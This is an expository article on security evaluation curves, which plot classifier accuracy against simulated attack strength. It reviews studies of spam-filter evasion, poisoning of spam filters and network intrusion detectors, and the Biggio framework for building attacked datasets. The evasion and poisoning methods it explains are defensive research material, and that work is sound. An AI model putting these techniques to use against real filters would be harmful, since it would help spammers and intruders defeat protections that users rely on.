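# Security evaluation curves: measuring classifier performance against attack strength

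## Test accuracy and what an attacker changes

A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the strength of a simulated attack. The horizontal axis shows the limit on what the simulated attacker may do, such as the maximum number of words a spammer may change in each message. The vertical axis shows a measure of performance, such as accuracy. The method comes from research on spam filters and network intrusion detectors, and people who test image classifiers now use much the same plot. The method is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks.

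### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Security work usually involves two classes, legitimate and malicious, such as wanted mail and spam or normal network traffic and intrusions. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training data, which consists of examples labelled with their correct classes. The designer then measures the classifier's performance on test data, which consists of labelled examples that the algorithm did not use.

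Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A simple spam filter, for example, has a weight for each word in its vocabulary, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the sum exceeds the threshold.

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious samples that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate samples that it flags by mistake. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a sample can raise both rates but never reduce them. In *ROC Analysis*, Flach (2016) gives an example with ten positive and ten negative items, each with a score between 0 and 1. If the positive items are malicious samples, a threshold of 0.5 catches seven of them and wrongly flags three legitimate ones. Raising the threshold to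 0.65 catches six and wrongly flags one.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn malicious sample scores higher than a randomly drawn legitimate one. The AUC for Flach's twenty items is 0.80.

That figure includes thresholds nobody would use. A spam filter that blocks a third of legitimate mail is useless however much spam it catches, so researchers in this area often consider only the part of the ROC curve with low false positive rates. AUC10% is the area under the curve for false positive rates from 0 to 10 percent. Its maximum is 0.1, and a classifier that guesses at random gets 0.005. Flach's items have an AUC of 0.80 but an AUC10% of only 0.04, because a legitimate item has the fifth-highest score.

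Even 10 percent is too high in some applications. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, point out that an intrusion detector that catches every attack but has a false positive rate of 1 percent would overwhelm its operators with false alarms, because attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, that detector raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

### What a test set can predict

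The designer has only the data already collected to estimate how the classifier will perform after deployment, so the standard method is to train on some of the data and test on the rest. A single split may give an unusually high or low estimate, so designers usually repeat the test with different splits. In K-fold cross-validation, as *Finite-sample and asymptotic analysis of generalization ability* (2016) describes it, the designer randomly divides the sample into K parts, tests on one and trains on the rest. The designer repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the results. With 10,000 emails and K = 5, the designer trains on 8,000 emails and tests on 2,000 in each of five rounds.

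Bootstrapping is the other common technique. The designer draws a training set from the collected data with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others (roughly 37 percent in a large data set) not at all. The left-out examples serve as the test set. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses this method to imitate independent draws from the true source of the data.

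Cross-validation and bootstrapping both rely on the standard assumption, stated in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), that training and test data are drawn independently from identical distributions. A distribution is the full pattern of which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. The accuracy estimate holds after deployment only if future data follow that distribution too, which is called the stationarity assumption. Neither technique can test this assumption, because both only reuse data the designer has already collected.

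Stationarity is often a tolerable approximation. For example, handwritten digits next year will look much like this year's. Cárdenas and Baras quote a joke about a standard collection of news stories for testing text classifiers: "the Reuters-21578 data set never tried to evade your classifier". Stationarity is a less safe assumption for spam, because spammers do try to evade classifiers.

When there is an adversary, future data also depend on which classifier the designer deploys. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that nearly all data mining algorithms assume the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers, for example, have a reason to misspell "refinance" only if the filter gives weight to that word. Two filters with identical test accuracy may therefore receive quite different mail, and no test set collected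 before deployment contains the spammers' reaction to either.

*Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), recounts how, in 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise, which made the images resemble the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out spam bots, and defenders moved on to classifiers that use low-level visual features. A text filter could have had excellent cross-validated accuracy on mail from 2004 and still been unable to handle the image spam that began a year later.

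Ordinary drift, such as the slow change in what people write about in legitimate email, also violates stationarity. Biggio, Fumera and Roli distinguish drift from attack in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014). The usual question about drift is how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, while their question about attacks is which changes an attacker could cause and how harmful those would be. They recommend the proactive approach of simulating plausible attacks and measuring the damage before deploying the classifier. The reactive approach of waiting for real attacks, collecting samples and retraining gives no protection against an attack that nobody has seen yet.

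### Describing the attacker

To simulate an attack, the designer first has to decide what kind. The broadest division is by when the attacker acts. In evasion, the attacker changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, without changing the classifier itself. Examples include adding innocent words to a spam message and altering the pixels of an image until an object recogniser names the wrong object. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) makes the same division, placing poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage.

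Attackers can poison training data even when they can't edit it directly, because many security classifiers retrain on what they encounter in use. Some intrusion detectors build a statistical model of normal traffic and regularly update it from live traffic. Anyone who can send packets to such a network can influence the model of normal traffic, for instance by sending harmless packets that resemble the intrusions they plan to carry out later.

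Within either kind, Biggio and colleagues ask the designer to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want to get malicious samples through while everything else works normally (an integrity violation), cause so many errors that legitimate users can't rely on the system (an availability violation), or extract private information. The attacker may also care about one particular email or about spam in general. These goals determine what the curve's vertical axis should measure. If spammers want their mail delivered, the detection rate at a low false positive rate matters most. For an availability attack, false positives matter as well.

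In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model and its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and few real spammers have a copy of the filter's weights, but designers still simulate white-box attacks to see the worst case. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker with no knowledge at all could do nothing, and that even someone making a black-box attack on an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has some idea of what the system is for.

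An attacker's capability covers whether they can alter training data or test data, how many samples they can alter, which features of each, and by how much. The application limits these changes. A spammer's message must still sell something. A malware author must keep the program working, and may therefore only be able to add instructions that never run. If the classifier counts instructions, those counts can then go up but not down.

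Attack strength, also called the attacker's budget, expresses the attacker's capability as a number. For evasion of a spam filter, it can be the maximum number of words changed per message. For poisoning, it can be the share of the training set made up of attack samples, which are data points created or modified to simulate the attacker's. For images, it is usually the largest permitted distance between the original and the altered picture, which deep learning researchers call epsilon. The designer fixes the attacker's goal, knowledge and other details of capability, then raises the attack strength step by step and measures the classifier's performance at each step.

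Attack strength measures how much an attacker is allowed to change, which is a poor guide to the effort required. Changing ten words takes a spammer almost no effort, whereas supplying 10 percent of a company's training data might take months of access. A budget of 10 on one curve therefore has no fixed relation to a budget of 10 on another, and two classifiers can be compared on the same plot only if they are tested against the same kind of attack, with the same assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

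### Reading the curve

Biggio and Roli illustrate the idea with two hypothetical classifiers, C1 and C2. C2 is more accurate when there is no attack, so a designer who looked only at ordinary test results would choose it. But C2's accuracy falls faster than C1's as the attack gets stronger, so the designer may prefer C1 instead. The following invented values roughly follow this pattern.

| Attack strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
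|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of C1 (%) | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 82 | 77 |
| Accuracy of C2 (%) | 96 | 94 | 88 | 70 | 45 | 30 |

The left end of the curve, at budget zero, is clean accuracy, meaning performance with no attack. Cross-validation or a held-out test set estimates this, so the curve includes the traditional result and adds performance under attack. In the table, C2's clean accuracy is four points higher.

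The slope shows how much accuracy the classifier loses with each unit added to the attacker's budget. If the attack is evasion and the attacker finds the best change to every input, C1's fall from 89 to 86 percent means that 3 percent of the inputs are still classified correctly after two changes but not after three. Researchers generally take a gentle slope as a sign of a more secure classifier. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), which tests classifiers this way against an attacker with perfect knowledge, states that more secure ones should "degrade more gracefully". The starting accuracy also matters, because a classifier that stays at 50 percent under every attack has a flat curve but is useless.

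A sudden drop, like C2's loss of 18 points between budgets 2 and 3, means that the attack starts to work on many inputs at about the same budget. If real attackers can reach that budget, good accuracy just below it is misleading. A designer who tests only at budgets 0, 2 and 5 would not know where between 2 and 5 the drop occurs. Such drops do occur in practice. When Biggio and colleagues simulated poisoning of an intrusion detector, the setting with slightly better clean performance fell behind its rival once attack samples made up only about 1 percent of the training data.

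That result also shows a crossing, a budget at which two classifiers change places. C2 is the better choice below the crossing, which lies between budgets 1 and 2, and C1 is better above it, so which classifier is more robust depends on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial Frontiers* about image classifiers, whose curves can cross or fall at different rates. Which side of the crossing matters depends on how much real attackers can do and how often they attack, neither of which the plot shows. A designer who expects attacks to be weak or very rare may reasonably choose C2 for its four extra points of accuracy.

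## How spam and intrusion studies came to vary the attacker's budget

Between 2004 and 2010, before security evaluation curves had a name, researchers simulated many attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors. They had to decide how much the simulated attacker could do. Some set one limit and reported the damage. Some chose a level of damage and reported how much the attacker had to do to cause it. Others raised the limit in steps and plotted the results.

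### A budget set by the spammer's costs

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between spammer and filter, and the spammer's budget follows from what it gains and loses in that game. Their simulated spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses units for every change. If the filter would block a message, the spammer finds the set of changes that gets it through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. In one scenario the spammer loses one unit per added word, which allows about 20 words per message. In another it loses 0.1 units per added character, which allows about 200 characters. In the third it replaces words with synonyms and loses one unit per replacement.

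The target was a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at ten times the penalty for missing spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, 477 when the spammer incurred a penalty for each added character, and 408 when the spammer could only use synonyms.

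These figures cover only two budgets, zero and 20 units, so they don't show whether adding five words would have been enough, but the spammer's calculation does. Let d(x) be the smallest budget that gets spam message x past the filter. The share of spam that gets through at budget b is then the share of spam messages with d(x) no greater than b, so recording d(x) for every message is enough to plot the whole curve.

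Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes. When the spammer added words, it missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. They assumed that the filter knows the spammer's costs for making changes and that the spammer does not know the filter has adapted.

### The number of words that frees half the blocked spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek instead fixed the damage, asking how many words typical of legitimate mail a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Volunteers on the email service Hotmail supplied the data by labelling some of their own messages as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages from before May 1, 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received between May 1 and 8. The filters had just under 290,000 features,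 including words from the subject and body and properties of the headers.

Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes, which calculates each word's weight separately, with a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression), which adjusts all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible. They set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 percent of legitimate mail. That rate is very high, but they attributed some of it to users mislabelling messages, and the filters were more vulnerable at 5 percent. At 10 percent, the maximum entropy filter had 31 percent fewer false negatives (spam messages let through) than naive Bayes.

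The two filters' weights were on different scales, so Lowd and Meek multiplied each filter's weights by a constant that put the median blocked spam message 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of -0.01 then lowers that message's score by 1 percent of the amount required to get it past the filter. Adding words whose weights total -1 gets the median message and every blocked message that scored below it past the filter, which is half of the blocked spam. If the words average -0.02, the spammer needs 50 of them.

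The rescaled weights suggested that the more accurate filter, maximum entropy, might be easier to evade. Its most negative weight was -0.63, compared with -0.13 for naive Bayes. Getting the median blocked message through therefore takes at least two added words with maximum entropy and at least eight with naive Bayes. How close a spammer can get to these minimums depends on how well they can find the words with the most negative weights.

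A spammer who cannot test messages on the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made mail look more like spam, because most email was already spam and much of it contained random words. The most frequent words in news articles, general English and online discussions did help, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are common in ordinary text but rare in a public archive of spam worked best. With the right source of ordinary text, 112 such words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 got half past the maximum entropy filter. The best source for each filter was the worst for the other.

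A spammer with an account on the mail service can do better by sending test messages. In Lowd and Meek's procedure, the spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the legitimate message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two messages differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked one. If the message now gets through, the word is good. A slower version also compares good words with spam-like words to find the good words with the largest weights. The table shows how many words get half of the blocked spam through the filter, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

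| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter is slightly harder than naive Bayes to beat by guesswork but much easier to beat with test messages. Lowd and Meek tried to fix this weakness by training the filter to prefer smaller weights. Attacks then needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Whether a spammer would send 60,000 test messages depends on how much the spammer stands to gain. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but 10,000 possibly too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

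A security evaluation curve shows a classifier's performance at each attack budget. Lowd and Meek fixed the performance, with half of the blocked spam getting through, and found the budget needed to reach it. Each word count in the table is therefore one point on a separate curve, and all six points are at the same performance level.

The budget needed for a given success rate is easy to compare across filters, and its units matter to a spammer. But it describes only one success rate. A spammer who sends millions of messages may be satisfied if 5 percent arrive. The number of words needed for that depends on how much of the blocked spam scored just above the threshold, which cannot be determined from the median.

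Lowd and Meek fixed a budget in one further experiment. Their spammer added words at random from a list of 1,000, stopping when the message got through or after 100 words. With a list of the best words, naive Bayes blocked 87 percent less spam than before the attack, and maximum entropy 99.9 percent less. Retraining the filters on attacked spam recovered nearly all of the loss. But the spammer kept using the old list, so the test does not show how the retrained filters would perform against a new search for good words.

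*Adversarial Learning* (2005), a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, deals with the budget for a single message. The spammer wants to get a particular message past the filter with as few changes as possible, and can learn about the filter only by submitting test messages. The spammer starts from a message that the filter accepts and counts each difference from the spam message as a change. The spammer then undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces any two changes with one wherever one is enough, until neither step is possible. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of remaining changes is then less than twice the minimum, provided that the filter is linear (it adds up weights) and its features record only whether each word is present. For such filters, a tester can therefore estimate d(x) to within a factor of two without seeing any weights.

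### Raising the budget in steps

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, plotted error rates against the number of features deleted from each test example. They wanted classifiers that do not rely too heavily on a few features, which may disappear when spammers change their vocabulary or a camera's pixels fail. Their training method assumes that an opponent will delete the K features that most help the classifier on each example, and chooses the weights that work best after those deletions. In a linear classifier, each feature's contribution to the correct answer is its value times its weight, with the sign reversed for one of the two classes, so the opponent deletes the K features with the largest contributions.

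They compared the new method with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. They deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image of a handwritten digit, in steps of 25, and up to 50 words from messages in two spam collections. On the digits, the SVM's error rose faster than the new method's. On spam from one author's mailbox, the new method had the lower error up to 20 deleted words, after which both did no better than always guessing the more common class.

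These plots resemble security evaluation curves but differ in two ways. First, Globerson and Roweis deleted the test features at random, although their training method is designed for the most damaging deletions. A spammer would remove the most incriminating words first, so the curves probably understate the damage that a given number of deletions can do. Second, Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each number of deletions, using held-out data with the same number of features deleted. The line for their method therefore joins several classifiers, each tuned for the number of deletions it was tested on, whereas a designer has to deploy one classifier before learning how strong the attack will be.

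Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, came closer to the later method. They sorted 36,674 messages by date, split them into eleven parts, and trained classifiers on each part and tested them on the next. They made 15 versions of each test set by adding between 0 and 500 good words to half of the spam messages, and tested the same trained classifiers on every version.

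Their own filter divides the words of each message into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, and flags the message if any group looks like spam. Good words added by an attacker go into the legitimate-looking group, so they do little to hide the other groups. The table shows the AUC of this filter and two ordinary ones.

| Good words added | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
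| Logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.883 | 0.702 |
| SVM | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.910 | 0.855 | 0.664 |
| Filter with word groups | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.933 |

Without an attack, the new filter performs worst of the three. It overtakes logistic regression between 30 and 40 added words, and by 500 words it performs much better.

The shapes of these curves depend on choices about the attack. Only half of the spam carried good words, so a filter that the attack defeated completely could still catch the other half. Logistic regression's detection rate fell from 0.986 to 0.567, not far above one half. The filters also used only 500 features, and about nine in ten of the added words were not among them, so only about 50 words in a budget of 500 could affect a filter. When Jorgensen and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the features and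 added every suitable word to every spam message, logistic regression's detection rate fell to 0.057 and the new filter's to 0.743.

### Poisoned mail and poisoned traffic

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter. Their attacker sends emails containing a very large number of ordinary words. Once the victim labels these emails as spam and retrains the filter on them, the filter starts to block legitimate mail with the same words.

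SpamBayes starts from a spam score for each word. If s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate training messages that contain it, the score is

s / (s + h).

Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.52. The scores of all the other words in the attack messages rise in the same way.

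Nelson and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the training messages, using 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. They plotted the percentage of legitimate mail that the filter labelled as spam, and the percentage it labelled as either spam or unsure. One attack used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1 percent, it made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail.

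Even an attack using 1 percent of the messages added a lot of text, because, as Nelson and colleagues pointed out, each attack message was enormous. At 2 percent of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words and other text items as the entire original training set, or about 86 percent of the combined text. The attack therefore looks much stronger on an axis that counts words than on one that counts messages. Nelson and colleagues argued that people are more likely to notice the number of messages, but conceded that an attack with less text would probably be harder to detect.

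In a second attack, they varied how much the attacker knew. The attacker wanted to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guessed each of its words with some fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30 percent of the words changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets, though this figure is rough because the experiment used only 20 target emails. They also fixed the probability at 50 percent and varied the number of attack messages. With 100 attack messages sent to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified 32 percent of the targets.

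Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the attacker's budget as extra network traffic. They attacked a detector that learns how traffic on a large network's links normally varies together and flags measurements that do not fit the pattern. It finds the pattern with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the few directions in which the data vary most. The attacker controls one site and plans to flood a particular route with traffic. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends useless traffic of widely varying volume along that route, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

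The researchers tested this poisoning on data from Abilene, a US research network, and plotted the share of floods that the detector missed against the increase in average traffic on the affected links. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 percent of floods. Adding 4 percent more traffic doubled the miss rate, and adding 10 percent raised it to 24 percent. An attacker who could see the existing traffic and add more when it was heavy did better than one who added traffic at random times.

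A more patient attacker did even better, with a 50 percent chance of evading the detector after raising the traffic volume by only 5 percent each week for three weeks. A plot with weekly traffic increase as its only axis would make this attack look half as strong as the 10 percent attack, although it succeeded twice as often. The same group later developed a defence against such poisoning in *Antidote* (2009).

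### Calculating the worst case

Simulations cover only the attacks that researchers thought of. Other researchers tried to calculate the worst that any attacker could do within stated limits. In an example from Cárdenas and Baras, an intrusion detector catches 75 percent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 50 percent. The attacker cannot change these rates but can choose p, the share of events that are attacks. The operator wants to minimize the total number of harmless events investigated and attacks ignored.

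An operator who always follows the detector makes errors at a rate of 0.5(1 - p) + 0.25p, which approaches 0.5 when attacks are very rare. An operator who never investigates makes errors at rate p. Cárdenas and Baras's solution is to follow the detector with probability 0.8 and otherwise not investigate. The error rate is then 0.8(0.5 - 0.25p) + 0.2p = 0.4, whatever p is, so the attacker cannot raise it by attacking more or less often, and the operator does not need to estimate how common attacks are.

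A guarantee like this also covers attackers with different aims, since it assumes an opponent who wants the operator to do as badly as possible. It is pessimistic, because few real attackers want exactly that. The guarantee also depends on the limits placed on the attacker, and here it fails if the attacker can disguise intrusions and so lower the 75 percent detection rate. Cárdenas and Baras add that the best strategies are often too hard to compute. All their evaluations produced a single number, and they listed evaluating security with performance curves as an open problem.

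Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, applied this approach to poisoning. They formally specified the learning method and the attacker's constraints, computed the optimal attack, and derived an upper bound on its impact. Their example was online centroid anomaly detection, which keeps a running average of the data it receives, the centroid, and flags any point too far from it. In experiments, they checked how close actual attacks come to the bound.

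A simple case shows how such a calculation can replace a simulated curve. Suppose the centroid is the average of n points, the detector accepts points within distance r of it, and every accepted point enters the average. The attacker moves the centroid furthest by always submitting a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the same direction. The first such point moves the centroid by r/(n + 1) and the second by r/(n + 2), so m points move it by about r × ln(1 + m/n) in total. With n = 1,000, moving the centroid by 2r takes about 6,400 attack points, and each further r multiplies the total number of points by about 2.7. No attacker who submits points one at a time can do better, so this is the worst case for every budget m.

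The calculation is this easy because the detector is simple. The calculation also assumes that only the attacker submits new points and that the detector never discards old ones. Discarding old points would help the attacker, since each new point would keep having a sizeable effect. For a spam filter trained on real mail, simulating an attack is usually far easier than proving a bound on all attacks.

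### Results that nobody could compare

When Biggio and colleagues proposed a general framework in 2014, they reviewed the simulations of this period. Most researchers, they found, had concentrated on a single application, classifier and attack. They had altered the data by rules specific to that problem, so a designer with a different problem had no general procedure to follow.

The results are also hard to compare, even for the same type of classifier. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter let through half of the spam it had blocked once nine words were added. Jorgensen and colleagues' logistic regression filter, which is the same type of model, still had an AUC of 0.968 after ten. Readers can infer very little from these figures about which filter was more secure. Lowd and Meek's spammer had sent almost 69,000 test messages to find the best words, while Jorgensen and colleagues drew words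 at random from a list that their filter mostly ignored, and added them to only half of the spam. Lowd and Meek also measured the share of blocked spam that got through at a fixed false positive rate, while Jorgensen and colleagues measured the area under the whole ROC curve.

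## Building attacked training and test sets from existing data

Biggio and colleagues proposed one general procedure instead of separate rules for each problem. The designer describes the attack as a few probability distributions, and a short algorithm uses them to build training and test sets from existing data.

### The model behind the data sets

The procedure describes each sample with three variables. X is the sample's feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier receives, such as a 1 or 0 for each word that a message does or does not contain. Y is the sample's class, legitimate or malicious. A records whether the attacker manipulated the sample. The model is

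p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A).

p(Y) is the proportion of samples in each class. An attacker can change it by sending more spam or by inserting malicious samples into a training set. p(A|Y) is the share of each class that the attacker manipulated. If 60 percent of mail is spam and spammers modify a quarter of it, the data are 40 percent legitimate mail, 45 percent ordinary spam and 15 percent modified spam. p(X|Y, A) describes what the samples of each kind look like.

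Biggio and colleagues assume that p(X|Y, A) is the same as in the collected data for samples the attacker did not manipulate. For manipulated samples, the simulated attack determines p(X|Y, A). The method therefore keeps the stationarity assumption only for the unmanipulated samples.

The designer specifies the model twice, once for the training data and once for the test data. Evasion changes only the test version, while poisoning changes the training version and can leave the test data unchanged.

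Writing an attack in this form reveals some hidden choices. In Jorgensen and colleagues' good word attacks, for example, the share of spam the attacker manipulated is 0.5 in most tests but 1 in the test with a fully informed attacker, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Drawing the samples

The designer first splits the collected data into one or more pairs of training and test sets, by cross-validation, bootstrapping or date. If the attack does not affect a set, the designer uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the designer prepares a pool of samples for each combination of class and manipulation that the attack requires. The unmanipulated pools are the legitimate and malicious samples in that set. The manipulated pools can come from any technique for simulating attacks, including the good word attacks of the earlier studies.

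Biggio and colleagues' Algorithm 1 then builds a data set of n samples by repeating three steps n times:

1. Draw a class from p(Y).
2. Draw whether the attacker manipulated the sample from p(A|Y).
3. Draw a feature vector from p(X|Y, A) if there is a formula for it. Otherwise pick one at random from the matching pool, leaving it in the pool so that it can come up again.

The designer trains the classifier on the resulting training set, measures its performance on the resulting test set, and averages the results over the splits. The designer then raises the attacker's budget and repeats the process.

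The third step lets the same procedure work with almost any attack, because it doesn't require a formula for what modified spam looks like. But a pool has a limited number of distinct samples. If the attack modifies each malicious sample in one fixed way, the pool cannot contain more attack samples than there were original malicious samples. If an attack can generate new samples without limit, the designer can run it during the third step instead of preparing a pool.

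### Evasion: modifying every spam message in the test set

Biggio and colleagues applied the procedure to spam filters using TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 emails in order of arrival and tested on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knows every word's weight and can add or disguise words in each message, up to a maximum number.

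The training set stays as it is. In the test set, the share of spam stays the same, and the spammer manipulates all of the spam and none of the legitimate mail. The designer accounts for the budget only by rebuilding the pool of modified spam for each maximum number of words.

For a linear filter, the most damaging changes are easy to find. The spammer goes through the vocabulary in decreasing order of absolute weight, adding missing words that have negative weights and disguising words in the message that have positive weights, until the budget runs out. Suppose, with invented weights, that a message contains "refinance" (2.0) and "cheap" (1.2) but not "meeting" (-1.5) or "draft" (-0.8), and that the filter adds a constant of -1.0 and blocks any message with a score of zero or more.

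| Words changed | Latest change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.2 |
| 1 | disguise "refinance" | 0.2 |
| 2 | add "meeting" | -1.3 |
| 3 | disguise "cheap" | -2.5 |
| 4 | add "draft" | -3.3 |

The message gets through after two changes, but the simulated spammer uses the whole budget. The additional changes matter because Biggio and colleagues measured AUC10%, which covers a range of thresholds, and a filter with a lower threshold might still catch a message that scores -1.3.

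Evasion curves take little compute to produce this way, because the designer trains the filter once and tests it on a new version of the same spam at each budget.

### Poisoning: adding attack samples to normal traffic

The second case was an intrusion detector that learns from normal traffic. It represents each packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in the packet's content. The training data were 20,000 legitimate packets that a web server received on one day. The test data were 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 malicious packets from known intrusions.

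The attacker inserts attack samples into the training data, and the budget is their share of the training set. This changes p(Y), because the training set otherwise contains no malicious samples. Biggio and colleagues kept the 20,000 legitimate packets and added attack samples until they reached the required share p. If m attack samples make up a share p of 20,000 + m packets, then

m = 20,000 p / (1 - p).

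The number of attack samples grows faster than their share of the training set. Dividing this number by 205 gives the average number of times each distinct malicious packet appears in the training set.

| Share of training set | Attack samples | Copies of each malicious packet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202 | 1 |
| 5% | 1,053 | 5 |
| 10% | 2,222 | 11 |
| 30% | 8,571 | 42 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 98 |

They stopped at 50 percent because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

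The attack samples were exact copies of the feature vectors of the 205 malicious test packets. Biggio and colleagues chose exact copies because they are the best case for the attacker, who wants the detector to learn to treat the planned intrusions as normal traffic. Training on these copies therefore makes the detector look worse, whereas copying test data into the training set is ordinarily a serious mistake because it makes a classifier look better than it is.

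An attacker could also send such packets without setting off an alarm. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusive packet destroys its harmful function but leaves its 256 numbers unchanged, because the detector only counts bytes. Another security tool that looks for known intrusions would probably let the shuffled packet through. Biggio and colleagues therefore inserted the feature vectors directly, without creating packets.

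Because the malicious packets are drawn with repetition, the 202 draws at a share of 1 percent pick only about 129 of the 205 packets. The larger number of draws at 5 percent picks all but about one. Further draws add almost no new points, so the curve between 5 and 50 percent shows how the detector responds as the same 205 points are given more weight. A real attacker with 20,000 packets to send could vary them, and the curve does not show whether that would do more damage or less.

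Repeating the same malicious packets in the training set is enough to have a large effect on this detector. Its designer limits the share of training packets it may leave outside the normal region, here to 1 percent. At a poisoning share of 30 percent, the training set has 28,571 packets, so the detector can leave out at most 285. Each malicious packet appears about 42 times, and identical copies are either all inside or all outside. The detector can therefore exclude only about seven of the 205 distinct malicious packets, and by its own threshold it must accept the rest as normal, both in training and in the test. It can still have a high AUC10%, which depends only on how the test packets rank against each other. To benefit from that ranking, an operator would have to reset the threshold using traffic known to be legitimate.

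### Attack samples that depend on the current training set

Algorithm 1 draws every sample independently, which models an attacker who prepares a batch in advance. A cleverer attacker chooses each poisoning sample based on what the classifier has already learned. The attacker in the centroid example above does this because the best place for the next point depends on how far the earlier points have moved the centroid.

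Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), designed such an attack on an SVM. The attacker copies a training point and flips its label, then retrains the SVM with this point included and calculates which small change to the point would most increase the SVM's error on a separate validation set. The attacker makes that change and repeats the process from the retraining step until the error barely increases. To add another point, the attacker starts again with the first one already in the training set.

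"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests its attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the example runs, a single attack image, about 1 percent of the training set, raised the test error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The same image did much less damage when it was only mislabelled and not yet optimized.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli's procedure handles these attacks by changing the order in which it generates samples. It first draws the class and manipulation status of all n samples, then fills in the unmanipulated ones, and finally adds the attack samples one at a time, computing each from the training set built so far.

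The attack samples for a budget of five include those for a budget of four, so one run of the attack gives the whole curve for one split of the data. But the designer has to run the attack again for each split, because attack samples optimized for one training set may have little effect on another. The results can also vary a lot between splits, as they did for Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who attributed this to their small data sets.

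Five points chosen together might also do more damage than five added one at a time, but Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left the problem of choosing points jointly for later work. Their attacker knows the training data and chooses the labels of the inserted points. A spammer who can send a filter's users any message still cannot make them label it as legitimate.

### Dependence on the collected data

Biggio and colleagues call their evaluation inherently data-dependent. Every attacked data set is made by rearranging or modifying samples the designer already had, so anything unusual about those samples affects the curve.

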